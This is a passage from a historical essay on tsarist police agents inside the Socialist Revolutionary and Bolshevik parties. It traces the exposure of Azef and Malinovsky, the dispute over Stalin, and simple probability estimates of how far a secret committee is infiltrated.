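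Only a few of the party's leaders had known about Bakai, and of these, only Azef had been in Warsaw at the time. Burtsev had also seen Azef riding through St Petersburg in an open cab while the police were arresting revolutionaries all over the city. He investigated the other leaders one by one until only Azef was left.

In August 1908 Burtsev set out his accusation against Azef in a letter to a friend at a party conference in London. The Central Committee found out and decided to act against Burtsev. Some members wanted to put him on trial, but the committee first sent Boris Savinkov, Azef's deputy, to reason with him. To prove Azef's loyalty, Savinkov told Burtsev in confidence what Azef had done for the Battle Organisation, but the operational details he gave fitted Burtsev's suspicion.

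### Lopukhin and the party court

Burtsev needed somebody who knew the police's side. Aleksei Lopukhin had directed the Department of Police until 1905 and left on bad terms. Burtsev arranged to meet him "by accident" on a train between Cologne and Berlin and talked with him for hours. Lopukhin said he had never heard of Raskin. Shortly before the journey ended, he added that the only provocateur he knew of was an engineer named Azef. The émigré writer Mark Aldanov thought Burtsev had swayed him by saying that Raskin was planning to kill the tsar and that Lopukhin would share the blame for any further deaths.

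Burtsev had an open letter to the party set in type and sent a proof to the Central Committee. He did not name Lopukhin, because he had promised not to. The committee appointed three famous revolutionaries, Peter Kropotkin, Vera Figner and German Lopatin, to try Burtsev for making unfounded accusations. Most of the leaders who took part attacked him, and Figner suggested that he should kill himself. Burtsev then broke his promise and described his conversation with Lopukhin on the train.

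The judges cleared Burtsev, but some party leaders still suspected a police manoeuvre. At Kropotkin's wish, Andrei Argunov of the Central Committee went to St Petersburg to check. Azef went there too, to ask his case officer, Aleksandr Gerasimov, for help. Lopukhin confirmed to Argunov what he had told Burtsev, and added that Azef and Gerasimov had both pressed him to take it back. On 10 December 1908 Lopukhin repeated his statement in London to Argunov, Savinkov and the party leader Viktor Chernov.

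On 5 January 1909 a majority of the Central Committee voted to kill Azef at once. A minority still hoped he might clear himself and won a postponement, during which he escaped.

Lopukhin said he had wanted to stop a double agent's terrorism. *The Exposure of Azef, a Modern 'Judas'* (1997) challenges this and gives serious reasons to think that the revolutionaries forced him to talk. If so, his word was weaker evidence at the time, because a frightened man may say whatever his questioners want. The visits from Azef and Gerasimov did not provide independent support, since Argunov had heard of them from Lopukhin. The government confirmed Lopukhin's claim when it arrested him on 19 January 1909 for helping the party to expose Azef, and when Stolypin told the Duma in February that Azef had been a police agent. A court sentenced Lopukhin to five years' hard labour, which the Senate reduced to exile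 in Siberia. Nicholas, who had hoped Lopukhin would get hard labour, pardoned him in December 1912.

Burtsev was patient and clever, but nearly all his convincing evidence came from people who had worked for the police. Russian Life (2006) also traces the leaks about Azef to police agents of doubtful loyalty. Burtsev's next successes relied on similar sources. Bakai brought him more than thirty names or aliases of police agents connected with Warsaw. Leonid Menshchikov, who defected from police headquarters, gave him the leads he used to expose Arkady Harting, the head of the Paris office, in June 1909. Harting turned out to be a former provocateur whom the French courts had wanted since 1890.

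### The charges against Malinovsky

The Bolsheviks already knew about Azef when Mensheviks made the first accusations against Malinovsky. The Menshevik leader Fyodor Dan received an anonymous letter about Malinovsky, and in January 1913 Julius Martov denounced him in an article signed only with the Russian initial of Martov's real surname. Stalin warned Dan and his wife Lydia, Martov's sister, that they would regret accusing Malinovsky.

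Two other accusations came from Lenin's own side. Nikolai Bukharin, a member of the Moscow committee, had distrusted Malinovsky from the start. Several times he had arranged a secret meeting with a comrade and found the police waiting, and each time Malinovsky had known about the appointment. The police eventually arrested Bukharin too, and he wrote to Lenin that the arrest had come just after he met Malinovsky. According to Spartacus Educational, Lenin replied that he would publicly brand Bukharin a traitor if he joined the campaign of slander.

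The other accusation concerned the arrest of Yelena Rozmirovich in Kiev in February 1913. Very few people had known she was coming. Her husband, Alexander Troyanovsky, set a trap by sending her father a registered letter that he intended the police to read. It said that he knew who had betrayed her and meant to settle accounts with the man. Beletsky later testified that he showed the letter to Malinovsky, who "became hysterical" and demanded her release.

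Troyanovsky inferred from her release that the police were protecting someone. To work out who, he went through the details of her journey, the people she had met and the circumstances of her arrest, and concluded that it was Malinovsky. He and Bukharin asked the Central Committee to bring Malinovsky before a party court. Lenin answered for the committee that spreading such rumours was worse than treason, and threatened to expel them. Bukharin gave in. Troyanovsky left the Bolsheviks and did not rejoin until 1921.

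Most of this story comes from David Shub, a Menshevik biographer of Lenin who got some dates wrong, but Beletsky's testimony confirms the central part. Krupskaya's later claim that the rumours came from Menshevik circles was therefore only partly true.

### The commission of 1914

When Malinovsky resigned from the Duma in May 1914 and fled abroad, his party did not know why. The remaining deputies published a statement in *Pravda* comparing him to a sentry who deserts his post. They had no facts to support a worse charge, and Badayev recalls that they put his behaviour down to nerves and a hot temper.

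Lenin was less calm in private than in print. In a letter that month he passed on a telegram from the deputy Petrovsky, who said that the slanderous rumours had been dispelled and blamed the Liquidators, the Mensheviks accused of wanting to give up underground work. Lenin added that the newspaper *Russkoye Slovo* had wired Burtsev, Russia's best-known hunter of police agents, that the suspicions were largely dispelled, and that his correspondent could imagine how worried he was. Burtsev had met Malinovsky in person, but nobody from the police had given him Malinovsky's name, and by his own account he did not begin to suspect him until the end of 1916.

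Malinovsky went to Lenin in Austrian Poland, where Lenin, Zinoviev and Yakov Ganetsky, a Polish Social Democrat, formed a commission to consider his case. Bukharin and Rozmirovich gave evidence against him. Malinovsky said that the police had found an old charge of attempted rape and had threatened to publish it unless he gave up his seat. The commission believed him. According to Krupskaya, it looked into all the rumours and could find no definite proof.

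Malinovsky's story that the police had used his criminal past to make him resign was convincing. It explained his panic, silence and flight, and it was shameful enough to sound like a confession. It was also partly true, because the police did know about his past. But the police regularly used such secrets to recruit people, so the commission should have asked how long they had known this one, and why they had used it only to make the leader of the Bolshevik deputies resign. By his own later account, they had used it to recruit him.

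Lenin had at least one moment of doubt. Krupskaya remembered that as they walked home from the Zinovievs', he stopped on a little bridge and said, "It may be true!" She told him it was nonsense, and he calmed down and began abusing the Mensheviks.

In June 1914 Lenin published an article refusing any joint inquiry with Martov and Dan. He called their accusations political blackmail and challenged them to make the charge over their signatures, so that an ordinary court could punish them for slander. The challenge was safe because the evidence that would have protected Martov and Dan in court was in the files of the police, who had every reason to hide it.

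### Proof in 1917 and the trial

Malinovsky joined the army when war broke out, and the Germans captured him. He spread revolutionary ideas among his fellow prisoners and won back Lenin's good opinion. Lenin sent him clothes, according to the history website Executed Today. In December 1916 the Bolshevik newspaper *Sotsial-Demokrat* announced that he had been "fully rehabilitated" after deserting his post.

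Three months later the monarchy fell, and investigators could read police files and question the police chiefs. The commission of inquiry published its evidence against Malinovsky on 16 (29) June 1917. Newspapers quoted Lenin's testimony as if he still did not believe Malinovsky was an agent. In *Strange Misquotations*, Lenin (1917) replied that he had been describing his earlier reasoning. He had told the commission that nothing could surprise him after Azef, but that he had seen "neither proof nor evidence" against Malinovsky. He had also reasoned that the party gained more from Malinovsky than the police could. Lenin did lack proof, but Bukharin and Troyanovsky had offered him evidence, and he had threatened them for it.

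Malinovsky returned to Russia in the autumn of 1918, although he must have known the newspapers had exposed him. He went to the Bolshevik headquarters in Petrograd three days running and demanded to see Lenin. On the third day Zinoviev had him arrested. A revolutionary tribunal tried him in Moscow on 5 November. Nikolai Krylenko, who had once worked with him, was among the prosecutors. The court had volumes of police documents and testimony from his former chiefs. Badayev lists Beletsky among the witnesses, but the Bolsheviks had shot Beletsky two months earlier, so the court presumably used his statements from 1917.

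Malinovsky spoke for six hours. He admitted the charges, blamed police blackmail and argued that his information had done little harm. A judge asked why he had taken the final payment of 6,000 roubles. He answered that the police would otherwise have suspected him of playing a double game. The judge pointed out that he had already proved his loyalty to them by handing over "our best comrades". Lenin sat through the trial, writing on a pad. The court sentenced Malinovsky to death, and guards shot him that night or early the next morning.

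Malinovsky also told the court that he had confessed everything to Lenin in 1914. The historian Bertram Wolfe asked why Lenin had cleared him against the evidence, and why Malinovsky returned once Lenin was in power. Malinovsky's claim deserves some caution, because he was facing execution and had good reason to make Lenin share the responsibility. He may also have meant the confession he certainly made in 1914, about the old criminal charge. Lenin's worried letter suggests he did not know Malinovsky was an agent, and he later told the writer Maxim Gorky that he had failed to see through "that scoundrel Malinovsky".

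### Why the judges cleared guilty men

Lenin's first reason for disbelieving the accusation against Malinovsky was that it came from Lenin's enemies. Martov and Dan would have gained from Malinovsky's disgrace whether or not he was guilty, so their accusation was weak evidence. Among the Socialist Revolutionaries, the writer Valerian Agafonov, who suspected Azef, also led an opposition group that thought the party's leaders too lax about the police. A rival's motive is a good reason to check his claim before believing it, but Lenin treated it as a reason not to check. He also dismissed Bukharin's suspicions as slander, although Bukharin was not a rival.

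The police did spread false charges, so any agent who was accused could claim that the charge was one of these. The Socialist Revolutionaries used this argument to explain away the letter of 1905, and some of them tried it again on Lopukhin's statement. But checking the facts can distinguish a true charge from a false one, and the party could have checked those in the Saratov letter without knowing who had written it or why.

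Both the revolutionaries and the police trusted agents who appeared to serve them loyally. Lenin pointed to *Pravda* and the Duma deputies as evidence of such service. The Socialist Revolutionaries trusted Azef because he had organised the assassination of the interior minister Plehve. The police trusted him too. Leonid Ratayev, one of his former case officers, wrote that Azef had given him so much accurate information that it had seemed monstrous to suspect him of also betraying the police.

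Finally, some of the judges had chosen the men they were judging. Lenin and Zinoviev had both backed Malinovsky for the Central Committee, so if he was a police agent, they had put one in charge of the party's work in Russia. Savinkov was in a similar position when he went to reason with Burtsev. The three judges of 1908 were at first strongly prejudiced in Azef's favour, but they sent someone to check. None of them had appointed him, and Kropotkin, an anarchist, did not even belong to the party. That probably mattered, though they also had a far better witness than was available in 1914, when Rodzyanko, the Duma's president, knew the truth about Malinovsky but kept it to himself.

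### How much a suspicion is worth

An example shows how such evidence should add up. Suppose that 1 in 10 people with access to an organisation's secret meetings is a police agent, about the share among the Socialist Revolutionaries registered in Paris. The police then raid a meeting, and what they knew beforehand matches what a particular member knew. Suppose this match would occur for 60% of police agents and 20% of innocent people.

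Out of 1,000 people with such access, 100 are police agents and 900 are innocent. The sign points to 60 of the agents and 180 of the innocent people, so a person it points to has a 60 in 240, or 25%, chance of being an agent. A second, independent and equally strong sign points to 36 of those 60 agents and 36 of those 180 innocent people, so a person both signs point to has a 50% chance of being an agent. This is quicker to calculate with odds, which start at 1 to 9. Each sign triples them, first to 3 to 9 and then to 9 to 9.

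The same calculation applies to good party work. Malinovsky's case officer wanted him to be an effective Bolshevik, because otherwise he could not have stayed close to Lenin. If 90% of loyal leaders and 80% of police agents in the leadership do valuable work, evidence of such work lowers the probability that a suspect is an agent only from 50% to 47%. Lenin's argument would have been strong only if the police had refused to let their agents help the party.

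| Evidence, added in order | How often it occurs with a police agent, compared with an innocent | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access to secret meetings | Starting point | 10% |
| One betrayed meeting | 3 times as often | 25% |
| A second, independent betrayal | 3 times as often | 50% |
| Valuable party work | 0.9 times as often | 47% |
| A former police director names him | 20 times as often | 95% |

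The last row, with an equally illustrative figure, shows why a witness like Lopukhin could settle a case that years of suspicion had not.

The signs that someone is a police agent must be independent of one another. Bukharin's betrayed appointments all pointed to Malinovsky, but if someone else had known about them all, every resulting arrest would have been misleading in the same way. Rozmirovich's arrest in another city involved different people, so it added more evidence than another Moscow arrest would have.

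The share of agents among the people investigated matters just as much. If only 1 person in 100 is a police agent, someone who shows two signs has about an 8% chance of being one, so about eleven out of twelve such suspects are innocent. After Azef's exposure, Bakai ran a secret unit for Burtsev that set out to investigate the income, friends and loyalty of every party member, and such a wide search was bound to produce many false suspicions.

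A party without a source like Lopukhin could still get evidence from the police by provoking them to react, as Troyanovsky did with his letter. In 1909 Burtsev caught Tatiana Tsetlin in a similar way, though he had not planned it. She belonged to a team that had just chosen the police official Dobroskokov as one of its intended victims. When Dobroskokov suddenly arrived in Paris, Burtsev, who already suspected Tsetlin, had him followed and saw her visit him. In 1912 Burtsev's staff wrote to the Russian embassy and consulate, posing as would-be informers. The police replied with addresses for meetings, and Burtsev found that real agents were sending their reports to two of these addresses. He identified two men by intercepting the mail.

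### The cost of each mistake

The Socialist Revolutionaries kept Azef in the party for more than five years after the first accusation. In 1905 alone he informed on 17 members of the Battle Organisation. The delay made his eventual exposure more damaging. *Final Years*, a chapter by Hughes (2024) on the veteran revolutionary Felix Volkhovskii, describes an enormous crisis of confidence in the party. Members attacked the Central Committee for acting so slowly, and sales of the party's publications fell. *The Exposure of Azef* concludes that the party never fully recovered and that the damage was fatal to its Battle Organisation.

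In Malinovsky's case, Lenin's refusal to listen to Bukharin and Troyanovsky did more harm than the verdict of 1914. Malinovsky kept his seat for about fourteen months after the police released Rozmirovich, and continued reporting to Beletsky for most of that time. The police had already paid him off by the time the commission cleared him, so its verdict mainly damaged the Bolsheviks' credibility and gave the Mensheviks a grievance that turned out to be justified.

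False accusations also did harm. Burtsev accused two innocent Russians on his own surveillance team, and both killed themselves. He also accused an activist named Smolyansky, based on intercepted letters, an unexplained income and a report that Smolyansky's brother was a police official in Russia. Mark Natanson of the Central Committee pointed out that the family was Jewish, so the brother could not have held such a post. Burtsev won anyway by reminding his comrades that they had trusted traitors before, as in Azef's case, an argument that could be used against anyone.

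Kronenbitter adds that many innocent people left the movement after accusations of this kind. Burtsev had to apologise publicly to some of the people he accused, including a few who really were police agents. His retraction left one of these agents, Emil Brontman, more secure than before. By mid-1914, about when the Bolsheviks were clearing Malinovsky, the revolutionary groups had stopped paying for Burtsev's work and lost their best investigator.

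How sure a party should be before removing a suspected police agent depends on the harm of keeping an agent compared with the harm of removing an innocent person. If keeping an agent does three times as much harm, removal makes sense once the probability that the suspect is an agent passes 25%. If the two do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. Keeping an agent does great harm when he is a leader who knows where people are hiding. The harm of removing an innocent person depends on the form of removal. If he is denied access to secrets for a few months, the party loses some of his work. Killing him cannot be undone, so the party should be almost certain of his guilt first.

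The revolutionaries often ignored this difference. After Tsetlin confessed, a party tribunal sentenced both her and a comrade named Sinkovsky to death, although she insisted he had never worked for the police. They survived only because too many others had seen people coming and going at the flat where the party held them.

The party was more careful with a man named Tsipin, who lived lavishly near Paris. Burtsev rightly suspected him, but Natanson's inquiries in St Petersburg came out in his favour, and two friends who questioned him in conversation got plausible answers to everything. Lacking proof, the leaders barred him from all meetings and told members to break off contact, but neither denounced nor cleared him. This protected the party's secrets with much less risk of injustice, and Lenin could have done the same with Malinovsky in 1913. The measure could still be harsh. In January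 1913 the party heard that Tsipin had shot himself on the train between Paris and Versailles.

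## What the police gained and lost

### Arrests and empty posts

The police made it very hard for the Bolsheviks to keep experienced people working inside Russia. Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist biographer of Lenin, names nine leading members, including Stalin and Sverdlov, whom the police arrested within three months of their return.

Arrests also opened posts that police agents could fill. *Lenin and Pravda, 1912-1914* (Elwood, 1972) reports that Sverdlov became chief editor of *Pravda* on 22 January 1913, with orders from Lenin to throw out the old editors. The police arrested him nineteen days later, and Stalin within another fortnight. Stepan Shaumian and another experienced Bolshevik turned the job down. Lenin complained that the Mensheviks had educated people by the score "while all ours get arrested". In May the editorship went to Miron Chernomazov, who had just come back from Paris.

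Elwood says Shaumian refused the post himself, contrary to the story that Malinovsky talked Lenin into preferring Chernomazov. Chernomazov probably became a police agent only that May, when the police arrested him on his return. If so, he was still an honest party member when he sat in on the planning for the Prague Conference. Elwood worked largely from letters written at the time, so his dates are probably more reliable.

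The police also learned what the party suspected. Chernomazov told Malinovsky that an officer had tried to recruit him and had shown detailed knowledge of party affairs. Malinovsky reported this at a meeting with Lenin and Zinoviev on 27 July 1913, and those present concluded that someone close to the six Bolshevik deputies was in touch with the police. That person was Malinovsky himself, who probably also wrote the police report on the meeting.

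### The underground in peace and war

In the summer of 1912 three Social Democratic organisations were competing in St Petersburg. Nikolai Bogdanov, the union secretary who was a police agent, led one of them, and the Mensheviks ran another. The third, the Bolsheviks' Petersburg Committee, had very few people and kept losing them to arrest.

Two years later the illegal party was hardly stronger. Elwood calls it "largely dormant and rife with provocateurs". The Central Committee's Russian Bureau had almost ceased to exist, city committees did not last long, and the party was producing only slightly more illegal leaflets. In July 1914 strikes in the capital approached the level of 1905. The police closed *Pravda* on 8 July, and the Petersburg Committee gave hesitant and contradictory instructions. Lenin had to ask friends in Berlin what was happening. The government restored order five days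 before the war began.

During the war the Central Committee proposed a new bureau to direct work inside Russia. Shlyapnikov, the Bolshevik organiser who brought the proposal to Petrograd, recalled that everyone approved except Chernomazov and a man named Starck. Starck wanted the Petersburg Committee to become the bureau. Most of its members disagreed, and Shlyapnikov thought it risky for the same people to sit on both bodies. Keeping them separate was sensible, because under Starck's plan any police agent on the city committee would have joined the national leadership without further vetting.

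Chernomazov was back among the leading Bolsheviks in the capital during the war, despite earlier suspicions that should have kept him out. In February 1914 a colleague had produced evidence that he was working for the police. The other editors thought it inconclusive and moved him to *Pravda*'s warehouse, and a few days later the Bolshevik deputies voted to remove him from every party post.

Chernomazov is the only certain police agent in this wartime group. Some accounts add Starck and, less confidently, the former deputy Shurkanov, but voting with Chernomazov does not prove that Starck was an agent. There was therefore at least one police agent, and possibly three, in or around the committee that Starck called the real centre of the party's work in Russia.

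### Lenin's argument that the party gained

Lenin told the commission of inquiry in 1917 that the police had misunderstood his party. They expected the Bolsheviks to organise an armed rising, and wanted Malinovsky on the Central Committee and in the Duma so that they could track every part of the preparations. But the party reached the masses mainly through *Pravda* and its deputies, and Malinovsky had to protect both to keep his position. In the testimony that Badayev quotes, Lenin conceded that Malinovsky had ruined individuals, but denied that he could hold back the party's growth or its influence over hundreds of thousands of workers.

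Lenin (1920) wrote in *“Left-Wing” Communism* that Malinovsky had sent scores of the best Bolsheviks to penal servitude and hastened the deaths of many, but had also been obliged to help educate scores of thousands of new Bolsheviks through the legal press.

Malinovsky was an active deputy. Lauchlan counts that he spoke 22 times in the first session of the fourth Duma and 38 times in the second. He also signed 54 interpellations, which are formal questions to ministers, and made five legislative proposals. This was much more than he needed to do to avoid suspicion. The police were paying for effective opposition speeches, even though they had toned some of them down.

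But Lenin had a motive for making this argument on both occasions. In 1917 he was explaining why he had trusted Malinovsky. In 1920 he was trying to persuade German Communists to work inside conservative trade unions, and needed an example of the value of legal work. Before Malinovsky was exposed, Lenin had used the same argument to doubt that there were any police agents in the leadership. This was poor reasoning, because the police could think an agent was worth having even if Lenin disagreed.

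Lenin's larger error was to credit Malinovsky with everything the legal party achieved, when the fair comparison is with what another Bolshevik would have done in his place. Lenin said that three of the other Bolshevik deputies worked more and more independently of Malinovsky and extended their influence over the workers, so the party could find capable deputies who were not police agents. Another worker in Malinovsky's seat might have spoken less well, but he would not have cleared his speeches with Beletsky. Lenin put *Pravda*'s following at 40,000 to 60,000 workers. If Malinovsky increased it by a twentieth, which is a generous assumption, he gained the party 2,000 to 3,000 supporters, not scores of thousands.

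The harm needs the same correction, because the police had other agents and would have caught some of Malinovsky's victims without him. They would have found it much harder to replace his access to the Central Committee, the deputies and people in hiding. New readers also did not make up for the people he betrayed, who included many of the few able to run a secret organisation.

### *Pravda* with and without police agents

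The history of *Pravda*, Lenin's main example, does not support him. St Petersburg trade unionists and the editors of *Zvezda*, a Social Democratic weekly, wanted a workers' daily before Lenin did. When Mensheviks suggested one in late 1910, he called it expensive and impractical. He agreed to it in principle at Prague, and on 19 January 1912 he discussed the plan in Leipzig with four other men, two of whom, Malinovsky and Shurkanov, were police agents.

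The police heard about *Pravda* three months before its first issue. Right-wing newspapers later accused them of financing the paper, but Elwood finds no evidence of this, and police reports show them trying to stop it. Workers' collections brought in 3,858 roubles, the Central Committee gave 4,000, the novelist Maxim Gorky gave 2,000, and a factory owner's heir promised 3,000.

Lenin testified that he and Zinoviev wrote for the paper daily and that party resolutions entirely determined its policy, but he published one article in its first twelve weeks. The editors cut his attacks on the Mensheviks, and over two years they rejected 47 of his articles, about one in seven, while printing at least 284. They did this because they wanted a paper free of factional quarrels, and there is no sign that the police prompted these decisions.

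Chernomazov was the police agent with real power at *Pravda*. Malinovsky had little to do with the paper, and was busy with the Duma election while others founded it. He took on some business duties after January 1913, but that September the Central Committee removed him from all the paper's affairs.

| Period | Who ran *Pravda* | Copies per issue |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 1912 | Editors from *Zvezda* | 40,000–60,000 |
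| Summer 1912 | Mostly the same editors | 20,000 |
| Spring 1913 | Bolshevik deputies, chiefly Petrovsky | 32,000 |
| Autumn 1913 | Chernomazov | 18,000 |
| Spring 1914 | Lev Kamenev | 40,000 |

Sales had also collapsed in 1912 under honest editors, so the fall in circulation alone does not prove that Chernomazov sabotaged the paper. The confiscations are better evidence. Between July and September 1913 the authorities seized 80% of issues. Lenin complained that Chernomazov was printing articles on subjects that gave the authorities grounds to close the paper, such as the party's conference that autumn. When Chernomazov was away for the first three weeks of December, a colleague took over and confiscations dropped sharply. Three weeks is a short period to judge by, and the Central Committee blamed the wider crackdown on pressure from the nobility. Still, the drop is hard to reconcile with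 Lenin's claim that a police agent had to protect the paper.

Kamenev took over after Chernomazov's removal, and the number of permanent subscribers doubled. With neither police agent helping to run it, the paper did its best work since its first weeks.

### Whether the split helped the Bolsheviks

Beletsky's orders to keep the Social Democrats divided led to the larger claim that the police built up the Bolsheviks and so helped them to power. In his 2002 book, Lauchlan treats this claim as part of what he calls the "Okhrana myth", a familiar story he thinks is not the whole truth.

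There is some evidence that the police achieved their aim. Beletsky wanted to prevent a broad socialist party like Germany's, and none emerged. By the summer of 1914 the Bolsheviks controlled most of the trade union boards and workers' insurance councils in St Petersburg and Moscow. Elwood credits *Pravda* with giving workers a loyalty to one faction that they had lacked before 1912. He also thinks that frustrated workers were turning to the Bolsheviks because their demands were more extreme, a shift the police had not arranged.

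An episode from December 1912 gives a rough idea of how much difference Malinovsky made. Eleven of the thirteen Social Democratic deputies voted to merge *Pravda* with *Luch*, the Menshevik daily. While they prepared the merger, all but two of the deputies agreed to write for each other's papers. The exceptions were Malinovsky, who had police orders to deepen the split, and Matvei Muranov, whom nobody has shown to be a police agent. Lenin then summoned the deputies to Kraków, and the plan collapsed when the Bolsheviks among them deferred to him. Malinovsky's support was useful to Lenin, but Lenin's own authority was probably enough to stop the merger.

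The police had not made the split permanent either. In March 1917 Kamenev and Stalin took over *Pravda* and moderated its policy, and Stalin told a party conference that unity with most of the Mensheviks was desirable. The editors printed only one article by Lenin before his return, and they cut a fifth of it to remove his attacks on moderate socialists. Almost three years after Malinovsky's departure, leading Bolsheviks were still open to reunion. The police probably made the quarrel of 1912–1914 more bitter, but they bear little responsibility for the October Revolution of 1917.

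### Stolypin's murder and the cost of scandal

The police's worst failure with an informer was the assassination of Stolypin, the prime minister, who as interior minister was also in charge of the police. On 1 (14) September 1911 Dmitri Bogrov, who had informed for the Kiev security section, shot him at the Kiev opera while the tsar was in the building. Stolypin died four days later.

Bogrov had told the head of the section, Nikolai Kulyabko, an invented story about terrorists planning to kill a minister. Kulyabko gave him a theatre ticket, believing that he would help protect the ministers there. Police rules called for checking one agent against another, but Kulyabko trusted the story.

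Some people suspected worse than carelessness. *The Accidental Terrorist* (Lauchlan, 2001) quotes Aleksandr Guchkov, leader of the moderate conservative Octobrists, who asked in the Duma whether someone had wanted to get rid of Stolypin. The historian Avrekh blamed "fools and bunglers". Bungling is more likely, since the police had already lost Sudeikin and Karpov to agents they trusted too much. But the government hanged Bogrov before questioning him fully, so it could not dispel the suspicion. Pavel Kurlov, the deputy interior minister, lost his post, and the Duma devoted two whole sittings that autumn to police provocation.

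Such scandals made it harder for the government to present itself as the defender of law. Nobody can measure how much support it lost because of them, and it was unpopular for many other reasons. In 1904, more than four years before Azef's exposure, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador noticed that educated Russians were indifferent to the murder of the interior minister, Plehve.

In 1913 Vladimir Dzhunkovsky, who said the police should "sniff rather than stink", ordered them to dismiss their agents in the army and in high schools. He decided to close all but three of the city security sections and cut more than 500,000 roubles from the budget. In 1914 he dismissed Mikhail von Kotten, head of the St Petersburg section, for keeping agents in the army.

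Police agents were withdrawn from the army partly because of scandal and partly because officers had always resented police spying as an insult to their honour. A later police director put agents back in the army in May 1916. Nine months later the Petrograd garrison mutinied, which decided the fate of the monarchy. Better reports might have given the government more warning, but Lauchlan doubts that any police measure could have stopped the army's growing disillusionment.

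Good information was of little use when ministers or the tsar would not act on it. In February 1914 Pyotr Durnovo, a former interior minister, warned Nicholas that war with Germany could end in revolution, but Nicholas went to war that summer. Durnovo had left the ministry in 1906, so his memorandum is little evidence of the value of police agents, but Lauchlan thinks it reflected what the political police also understood. The government did act on some warnings. In 1885 a gendarme reported that factory workers lived little better than serfs had and would one day turn to politics, and reports like his helped bring about laws on factory conditions, though not political reform.

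### The Bolsheviks in February 1917

Lauchlan concludes that the police paralysed the organised opposition between 1914 and 1917 but won only a "futile victory". Professional revolutionaries were conspicuously absent when the monarchy fell. He had earlier judged that neither side won outright between 1906 and 1914. The two verdicts are compatible, because before the war the Bolsheviks' underground was broken but their legal following was growing, and the government then closed their newspaper and exiled their deputies.

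There is stronger evidence that the police kept the Bolshevik organisation weak than that they made the party strong. But police agents were only one cause of the organisation's weakness. The authorities could close *Pravda* and exile people without trial whether or not they had an agent inside the party. Agents mainly helped them choose whom to arrest and when.

Shlyapnikov would have rejected the view that the party was marginal. On wartime visits to Moscow, Nizhny Novgorod and other cities, he found that people who had once shunned illegal leaflets now asked for them. He was describing the success of his own work, and demand for leaflets is better evidence of anger at the government than of a strong party. But the demand does show that the police had not cut the Bolsheviks off from the workers.

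The police had built their system to find and remove members of small conspiracies, and it gave them much less control over crowds. Even in 1905, the Socialist Revolutionaries, the main terrorist party, claimed only 44 of 591 terrorist attacks. In July 1914, strikes spread although the Petersburg Committee could not lead them, and the February Revolution began without a party plan that an informer could have betrayed.

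The police had also left most of the Bolshevik leaders alive. Kamenev, Stalin and Muranov returned from Siberia to Petrograd on 12 March 1917, thirteen days after the revolution there. Years of arrests had kept the party from acting, but it could still recover once they stopped.

### Suspicion and the dispute over Stalin

After Malinovsky, a long record of party work no longer proved that a Bolshevik was loyal. Lauchlan writes that by the mid-1920s the Soviet secret police were leading a hunt for former tsarist agents. Some of the people the Soviet authorities prosecuted, such as Pechkovsky of Vologda, had been real informers.

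Stalin himself was suspected of working for the police. The best-known evidence is a letter dated 12 July 1913 and signed by Colonel Eremin, head of the Special Section at police headquarters. According to *Stalin’s Great Secret?* (Lee, 2013), it informs an officer in Siberia that Stalin, who had just arrived there as an exile, was a former police collaborator. The journalist Isaac Don Levine, who had earlier dismissed the rumours about Stalin for lack of documents (Lee, *Stalin’s Great Secret, by Isaac Don Levine*), obtained the letter after the Second World War and published it in the 1950s. Most historians think the letter is a forgery. One objection is that Eremin had left the Special Section for a post in Finland the month before its date.

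Brackman, a survivor of the Soviet labour camps, argues that a secret file proved Stalin had worked for the tsarist police. He believes that the file's discovery in 1926 and Stalin's efforts to suppress it explain the purges of the 1930s. Lee (2023), in *Stalin in London*, objects that Brackman built his case on the word of Alexander Orlov, a Soviet secret police general who defected and had misled his American questioners about other matters.

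In 1997, Fischer still called it an open question whether Stalin had been a police informer. After many years in the Russian archives, the historian Oleg Khlevniuk found no evidence that he had, according to *Book review* (2015), a review of Khlevniuk's biography of Stalin. Lee rejects Orlov's story but thinks the full history of Stalin's relations with the police has yet to be written.

Stalin could have been an agent despite his exile from 1913 to 1917, because the letter describes him as a former agent and the police also arrested agents they were still using. Khlevniuk's failure to find evidence is a stronger reason to doubt it, because the Special Section's files, where a record of such an agent might be expected, survived almost whole. Other offices lost or destroyed many of their papers, so nobody can prove that Stalin never informed. But without a reliable document against him, he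 should not count as a police agent in an estimate of how far the police had penetrated the party.

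## How to estimate a secret organisation's exposure

The Prague Conference put at least one police agent on a Central Committee of seven, and a tenth of the Socialist Revolutionaries registered in Paris worked for the police. To apply such figures to another organisation, one has to judge what share of its members are police agents, how likely an agent is to reach an important post, and how much he could learn there.

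### Five conditions behind the infiltration

The police's success against the Bolsheviks and the Socialist Revolutionaries rested on five conditions:

1. Members came from people the police could also reach. In Vologda the gendarmes had no secret agents among the exiles in late 1907, and informers throughout the community about four years later.
2. The police could arrest a member and bargain with him, which is how they recruited nearly all their high-level agents.
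3. The parties judged loyalty by service, which the police could arrange, as they did when they helped Malinovsky into the Duma.
4. The centre held the most knowledge. Lenin wanted it to have names and addresses from every circle, and Malinovsky knew where people in hiding were sleeping.
5. Leaders distrusted accusations. Lenin threatened to expel the two Bolsheviks who accused Malinovsky, and the Socialist Revolutionaries took more than five years to believe the charges against Azef.

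The number of police agents in an organisation depends largely on where it recruits and what deal the police offer members they arrest. Agents rise more easily when the organisation judges loyalty by service, and they stay in place when it distrusts accusations. The harm they do at the centre depends on how much the centre knows. A workers' party has to recruit among workers and cannot stop the police from arresting them, but it can decide how to judge loyalty, who holds members' names and who hears accusations.

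All five conditions are drawn from parties that the police penetrated, so they explain how infiltration worked but do not show how often organisations with the same weaknesses escape it. An organisation that lacks one of the conditions can still be infiltrated. For example, the police did not need to arrest Zinaida Zhuchenko or Yulia Serova to recruit them, because Zhuchenko volunteered and Serova first offered her information by letter.

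### The chance that a committee contains a police agent

Suppose that a share p of the members are police agents, and that the organisation fills a committee of n people by drawing names at random. Each person drawn is honest with probability 1 − p, and all n are honest with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one police agent is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

In Paris, 14 police agents among 140 people give p = 10%. For a committee of seven, 0.9^7 is 0.48, so the chance of at least one police agent is about 52%. (Drawing seven names from exactly 140 people gives 53%, because each honest person drawn slightly raises the share of police agents among the rest.)

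| People on the committee | 2% are police agents | 5% are police agents | 10% are police agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| 7 | 13% | 30% | 52% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 88% |

The last row matters even for a small committee. If arrests keep emptying seats, twenty people may serve on a committee of seven within a few years, and any of them can tell the police what he learned there. Over a long period, n should include everyone who has served.

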